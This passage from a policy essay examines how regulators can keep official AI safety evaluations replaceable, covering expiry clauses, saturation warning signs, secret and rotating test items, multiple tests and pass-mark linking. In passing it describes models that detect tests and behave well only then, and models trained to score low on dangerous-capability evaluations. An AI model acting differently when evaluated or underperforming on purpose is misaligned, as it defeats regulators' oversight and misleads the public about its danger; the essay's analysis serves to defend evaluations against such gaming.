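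Fixed measures also help a regulator treat companies equally. Suppose one developer releases a model in March after passing the official test, and the regulator introduces a harder test in June. A competitor with an equally safe model might fail the new test in September and have to stay off the market while the first model remained on sale. The regulator could make the first developer take the new test too, but then any approval could be lost when the test changed. Letting developers choose their own tests creates a different inequality, since a company that chooses a hard test can look worse than one that chooses an easy one.

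A body that can change a measure quickly can also change it for bad reasons. France and Germany may be right that the EU's threshold is too low, but they wanted to raise it partly to help their own companies. A regulator revising a technical test would rely on experts, many of whom work for the developers it regulates. Abdu and Jacobs also point to political pressure from above. In June 2025 the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a mission it described as pro-innovation. If official tests had depended on that body's judgement, companies and the public might have wondered whether the tests would change too. A legislature can also make bad changes, but it has to vote on them in public.

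However, keeping a measure fixed favors some parties over others. When the old exposure limits returned, employers who would have had to spend money to meet the 1989 limits benefited, and their workers were worse off. A developer whose model does well on an outdated safety test would similarly benefit from a law that made the test hard to replace. That developer could sincerely argue for keeping the test for the sake of predictability.

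The arguments for fixed measures are more persuasive for a computing threshold than for an evaluation with a pass mark. The threshold mainly determines which developers have to test their models. If it is too low, some companies do unnecessary work, and if it is too high, the Commission can still designate a dangerous model individually. A pass mark would determine which models count as safe enough, and developers would train for it. That training can change what the score means, whereas a count of operations stays accurate however much computing power a developer uses.

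## Ways to keep an official evaluation replaceable

Lawmakers can keep developers' duties stable while allowing the test for compliance to change, as long as they decide in advance when to retire a test and how to replace it. Regulators and test makers have several ways to do this, but each addresses only some of the ways a test can fail, and all have drawbacks.

### Expiry unless somebody revalidates the test

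In the summer 2026 issue of Issues in Science and Technology, Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argued that every major evaluation framework should carry a sunset clause, which would make a benchmark invalid unless somebody periodically showed that it still worked. They reason that every measure decays when companies compete hard enough to do well on it, so regulators should plan for this from the start. US drug law has no such clause for qualified tools.

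An expiry date means that whoever wants to keep the test has to provide evidence for keeping it. This is most useful against outdated tests, because their scores may not show that anything is wrong.

The American National Standards Institute, which approves voluntary technical standards, already works this way. The organisation responsible for a standard is supposed to revise, reaffirm or withdraw it within five years, and the approval ends after ten years if it has done none of these. Those periods are much too long for AI. FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, was saturated 14 months after its launch. If a test is equally likely to fail at any time between reviews, it stays official after failing for half the interval on average, which is two and a half years with five-year reviews and six months with annual ones.

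Shorter intervals mean more work, and tired reviewers may start renewing tests without examining them. The regulator also has to decide what happens if a test expires and no replacement is ready. If developers needed a pass to release a model, expiry would either stop all releases or let every model through untested. Developers who expected models to be let through would have a reason to obstruct the replacement.

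If a qualification lapsed, developers would still have to show that their models were safe, but each would have to persuade the regulator that its chosen test was suitable. That inconvenience would give them a reason to help renew or replace the official test.

### Reviews triggered by warning signs

A regulator can also start a review early when results look suspicious. Gasser and colleagues list four warning signs: sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the best systems, gains on the test that don't appear in real use, and contamination.

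Shrinking differences between top scores are easy to turn into a rule. A regulator could promise to review an evaluation whenever the saturation index devised by Akhtar and colleagues, which rises as those differences shrink, passed 0.7. It would have to publish the exact formula first, because the result depends heavily on how the formula treats the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to write the rules for revising and retiring a benchmark when they create it, before anyone knows which developer the rules will help.

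This rule would wrongly cancel some dangerous-capability evaluations. Suppose the best model completes 2% of 500 dangerous tasks and the fifth-best completes 1%. The index is then about 0.93, but the test may be working as intended, since models that can't do the tasks should all score near zero. A high index should therefore prompt a review of the test rather than cancel it.

Another check compares scores on public and secret questions. If a developer has tuned its system to the public questions, the system should do noticeably worse on the secret ones. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) applies this check to a system that solves visual puzzles. The system scored 76.1% on the 120 public puzzles used to tune it and 72.9% on puzzles it had not seen before, which the paper interprets as a sign of limited overfitting. But with about 120 puzzles in each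 set, the difference has a standard error of 5.6 points, so the check could have missed a fairly large effect. The two sets also have to be equally hard. They probably weren't in the first version of these puzzles, where *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes the public set as generally easier.

An official evaluation needs an expiry date even if it is monitored for warning signs, because those signs can be misread or absent. Falling scores on a gamed dangerous-capability evaluation can look like improved safety, and an outdated test could pass all of these checks except a comparison with real use.

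### Secret items and the ARC puzzles

Keeping questions secret stops developers from training on them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, has used secret questions for years, with some failures. In its first two benchmarks, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

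One failure came from reusing tasks. Organisers ran four competitions between 2020 and 2024 with the same 100 hidden tasks, and *ARC-AGI-2* estimates that they disclosed about 10,000 scores. A team could change its program, submit it again and see whether the score rose. Each score revealed very little, but over thousands of submissions teams could adapt their programs to the tasks without seeing any of them.

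The foundation published ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 with new hidden tasks, but Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) concluded in *ARC Prize 2025* that these were too similar to the public ones. A developer could ask a model to invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The foundation thinks developers could do this with millions of puzzles, which would leave few hidden tasks unfamiliar to the model.

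The evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as the benchmark does. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether any developer had done this on purpose, or how much it had raised scores.

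For the third benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation designed the hidden tasks to differ from the public ones. The tasks are simple video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal. The 110 hidden games are harder than the 25 public ones and work differently. The foundation never reports official scores on the public games, because a program that replays human moves can get 100% on them.

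An early trial supported this caution. The foundation hired researchers to write software that would help models play, and let them see only three games. On one of the other games, the software raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the score stayed at 0%. A regulator that tested only the first of these two games would have badly overestimated the system.

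When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score on its hidden games was 0.5%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that used features designed by OpenAI. Much of this may be real improvement, but secrecy and unfamiliar tasks didn't keep the benchmark difficult for long. The benchmark was also expensive to build and run. The foundation set up its own game studio, had ten people try each game, and put the cost of testing one leading model at tens of thousands of dollars.

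Testers usually have to send secret questions to the developer's computers, where they might leak. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a way to avoid this. Google DeepMind and its partners, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, put a small Gemini model and the testers' confidential questions into a sealed computing environment. Cryptographic checks are meant to assure both sides that Google can't read the questions and the testers can't copy the model. The environment runs on Google's own cloud service, so the testers still rely partly on Google's technology. Even if the questions stay secret, a developer can train on similar ones.

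### Rotating items

MLCommons, an industry non-profit, wants to replace test questions continuously. Its benchmark AILuminate gives a chatbot prompts that invite harmful answers, in 12 categories such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades how well it avoids giving them. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12,000 practice prompts, which developers can use to improve their systems, and another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps hidden for official grading.

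MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) describes how the rotation would work. MLCommons would use statistical methods borrowed from school and medical exams to estimate how well each prompt separates safer systems from less safe ones. When a prompt stops doing so, perhaps because every system now handles it well, MLCommons would replace it with one from a reserve. Staff would then check that the set still covers every category at a suitable range of difficulty, and commission new prompts to fill any gaps.

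Rotation deals with leaked questions, and it can delay saturation if the new questions are harder. A regulator could qualify the replacement procedure along with the test, so that swapping out a faulty question wouldn't require a new review.

There is little evidence yet of how well this works. MLCommons was still building the system in 2026, and it expects AILuminate to degrade over time even with it. MLCommons reports that BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks, gave AILuminate 75 out of 100 for longevity, compared with a median of 5 among 26 benchmarks. AILuminate is too new for anyone to know whether that rating is right.

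Rotation also depends on developers' cooperation. Their systems would normally block an account that sent thousands of harmful prompts, so MLCommons sends its prompts through special channels agreed with each company. The company therefore knows which prompts belong to a test, and a dishonest company could answer them with a more cautious model. A regulator could guard against this by sending some prompts from ordinary accounts.

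New questions of the same kind still teach developers what to expect, so a regulator also has to renew the kinds of task. The model by Truong and colleagues gives a rough guide to how many tasks to use in each round, balancing noise in the score against what the round reveals to the developer. Suppose there are *N* possible tasks, scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of *σ*, and the regulator renews a share *ρ* of its task mix each round. The best number of tasks is then:

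*k* = *σρN* / (√(*ρN*) − *σ*)

With 400 possible tasks, a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a tenth of the mix renewed each round, *k* is about 3. If the regulator renews 40% each round, *k* rises to about 7, so faster renewal allows a larger test. But the formula adds noise and lost breadth with equal weight. If each task were a single question, a score based on seven of them would have a standard error of about 19 points out of 100, which is too large for a pass mark. A regulator would have to use many more questions and accept that developers would learn its habits sooner. It may also struggle to renew tasks at this rate. HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford, added only about 20 in five years.

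### Several tests at once

Gaming several tests takes more work than gaming one. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a unit of broad work adds one point of real quality, while a unit of test-specific work adds three points to one test and nothing to quality. Suppose also that a product must pass every test and is 30 points short on each. Broad work raises every score, but test-specific work must be repeated for each test.

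| Number of tests | Units of broad work needed | Units of test-specific work needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 |

With four tests, honest improvement takes less effort than gaming. This result depends on each test requiring a different trick. If a model can detect tests in general and behave well whenever it does, a fourth test adds almost nothing to the effort of gaming. At least one measure should therefore come from ordinary use, just as meters in European cars now record fuel consumption on the road.

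Gasser and colleagues recommend reporting such measures separately, because a combined score can hide a loss in one area behind a gain in another. They also want evaluators with different incentives. For example, an insurer that would have to pay for any harm has a reason to be strict, while a laboratory that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient.

The main drawback, apart from the extra testing, is that more safe models will fail. If each test wrongly fails 5% of safe models, and the errors are independent, about 19% of safe models will fail at least one of four tests. The regulator could lower each pass mark, but that would also make it easier for dangerous models to pass.

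### Qualifying a property instead of a test

The EvalEval Coalition (2026), which produced the saturation study, warns that fixed lists of benchmarks in governance are especially vulnerable because officials often can't update them as fast as the benchmarks go stale. A regulator could avoid such a list by qualifying the property it cares about and leaving the choice of test open.

There is a precedent in drug regulation. Under the FDA's 2020 guidance, qualifying a biomarker does not endorse "an exclusive technology or measurement method", so when the agency qualified the liver enzyme GLDH, it didn't require every laboratory to use the same chemical test for ever.

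An AI regulator could do the same with a property such as "gives a novice material help in making a biological weapon". It would publish one accepted test, along with the evidence linking that property to harm. If the test saturated, the regulator or a developer could propose another, and the evidence about harm would still apply. This would remove much of the advantage an old test has from coming first.

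New AI tests are harder to check than new biomarker tests. The amount of an enzyme in a blood sample doesn't depend on how a laboratory measures it, and a new method can be tried on samples with a known concentration. Nobody has a model with a known amount of weapon-making ability, so a new AI test would probably be judged by how well its results agree with the old one's, which favours tests that share the old one's faults. A regulator could partly solve this by making its own reference models. It might train one copy of a model on dangerous material and another on harmless material, then reject any test that couldn't distinguish them.

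A choice of tests also lets developers look for the easiest. Suppose five accepted tests are equally hard and each score has a standard error of 3 points. A developer that took all five and reported only the best result would gain about 3.5 points by luck, and more if one test was actually easier. The regulator could prevent this by making developers name their test before running it.

### Carrying a pass mark from an old test to a new one

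When a regulator replaces a test, it needs a new pass mark that is as strict as the old one. The usual starting point is to run both tests on the same models and find the scores that put a model in the same position within the group. If the old test has a mean of *m*₁ and a standard deviation of *s*₁, and the new one has *m*₂ and *s*₂, an old score of *x* becomes:

*y* = *m*₂ + *s*₂ × (*x* − *m*₁) / *s*₁

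Suppose the models average 60 on the old test, with a standard deviation of 10, and 40 on the new test, with a standard deviation of 15. The old pass mark of 70 is one standard deviation above the mean, so the new pass mark is also set one standard deviation above the mean, at 40 + 15 = 55.

The new pass mark is less exact than it looks. If only 12 models took both tests, and their scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the new mark would be about 4 points, so the mark that matches the old one could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 62.

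The method breaks down as the old test saturates, because the formula divides by a standard deviation that shrinks towards zero. The table shows what happens if the regulator waits and converts the same pass mark of 70 using later, better models.

| When both tests are run | Old test: mean and standard deviation | New test: mean and standard deviation | New pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 and 10 | 40 and 15 | 55 |
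| Late | 90 and 4 | 70 and 15 | −5 |
| After saturation | 98 and 0.6 | 80 and 15 | −620 |

A pass mark of −620 is meaningless. Once models score about 98% on the old test, the differences between their scores are no longer informative. On a 500-question test, chance alone would give models with a true score of 98% a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

The regulator needs a period when the same models get a useful range of scores on both the old test and the new one. Adding older, weaker models would restore the spread of scores on the old test, but those models might all score close to zero on a new test designed for better ones. For a benchmark that lasts 14 months, the successor therefore has to be ready within the first several months, while the original still seems to work well.

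Training models for the old test also distorts the link between the two tests. Suppose the early models would have averaged 50 on the old test without special preparation, and that preparation added 10 points to each score without improving the models or changing their scores on the new test. Without the added points, the old pass mark of 70 would have been two standard deviations above the mean, and the new pass mark would have been 40 + 30 = 70. With the inflated scores, 70 is only one standard deviation above the mean, so the new pass mark is 40 + 15 = 55, which makes the new test 15 points more lenient.

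The distortion also favours developers on dangerous-capability evaluations. Suppose a score of 70 or more on the old test triggers extra safeguards, and developers have trained their models to score 10 points too low, so that the average is 50 instead of 60. The threshold on the new test is then set at 70 when it should be 55, and a model can be considerably more dangerous before the safeguards apply.

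A regulator could reduce the problem by using models from before the old test became official to link the old and new tests. AILuminate instead grades a system by comparing its number of unacceptable answers with those of several openly available reference models, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*. Suppose a system must fail half as often as a reference model to pass. If the reference model fails on 4% of the old prompts and 6% of the new ones, the limit moves from 2% to 3% without a formula linking the tests. But this works only while the reference models stay the same, and replacing them would raise the linking problem again.

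Both approaches carry over an old standard, even if it was wrong. When the new test measures something different, or nobody trusts the old scores, it would be better to set a new pass mark based on evidence about harm.

### Outside checks, comparison over time and control

Secret questions make it harder for outsiders to check a test. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that researchers can't reproduce results from a hidden test set. For example, the experiments in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) had to use 400 public puzzles because the service for testing on hidden ones didn't accept the kind of system being tested, so the results weren't directly comparable with those of rival systems.

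Secrecy is a more serious problem when a developer wants to appeal. After the errors in FrontierMath, a developer that failed a secret official test could reasonably suspect the answer key but would have no way to check it. Independent experts could inspect the questions in confidence and rule on appeals. The regulator could also publish questions after retiring them, though this would show developers what to expect. MLCommons plans to keep its prompts private but publish its methods and its criteria for replacing prompts, which would let outsiders criticise the process but not find a badly written question.

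Frequent revision makes it harder to compare models over time, and comparability with earlier results is part of what keeps measures such as the Hamilton scale in use. Linking scores between the old and new tests helps, but the errors accumulate. If each link has an independent standard error of 4 points, four replacements in a row give a standard error of about 8. The regulator could keep running the old test for the historical record without using it for approval. This would cost extra, but developers would have less reason to game the old test.

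Whoever controls the revisions can also weaken the test. The contributors to AILuminate, for example, include staff from Google and Meta, which both make chatbots of the kind it grades. If an official chose convenient models to run on both the old and new versions, or waited until developers had inflated their scores on the old one, the linking formula would produce a lower pass mark while appearing neutral.

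Publishing each model's results on both versions would make this harder to hide, especially if the regulator had to explain every case in which a model failed the old version and passed the new one. It would not protect against inaction, because if tests expire automatically, a government that wants less testing only has to not renew them.
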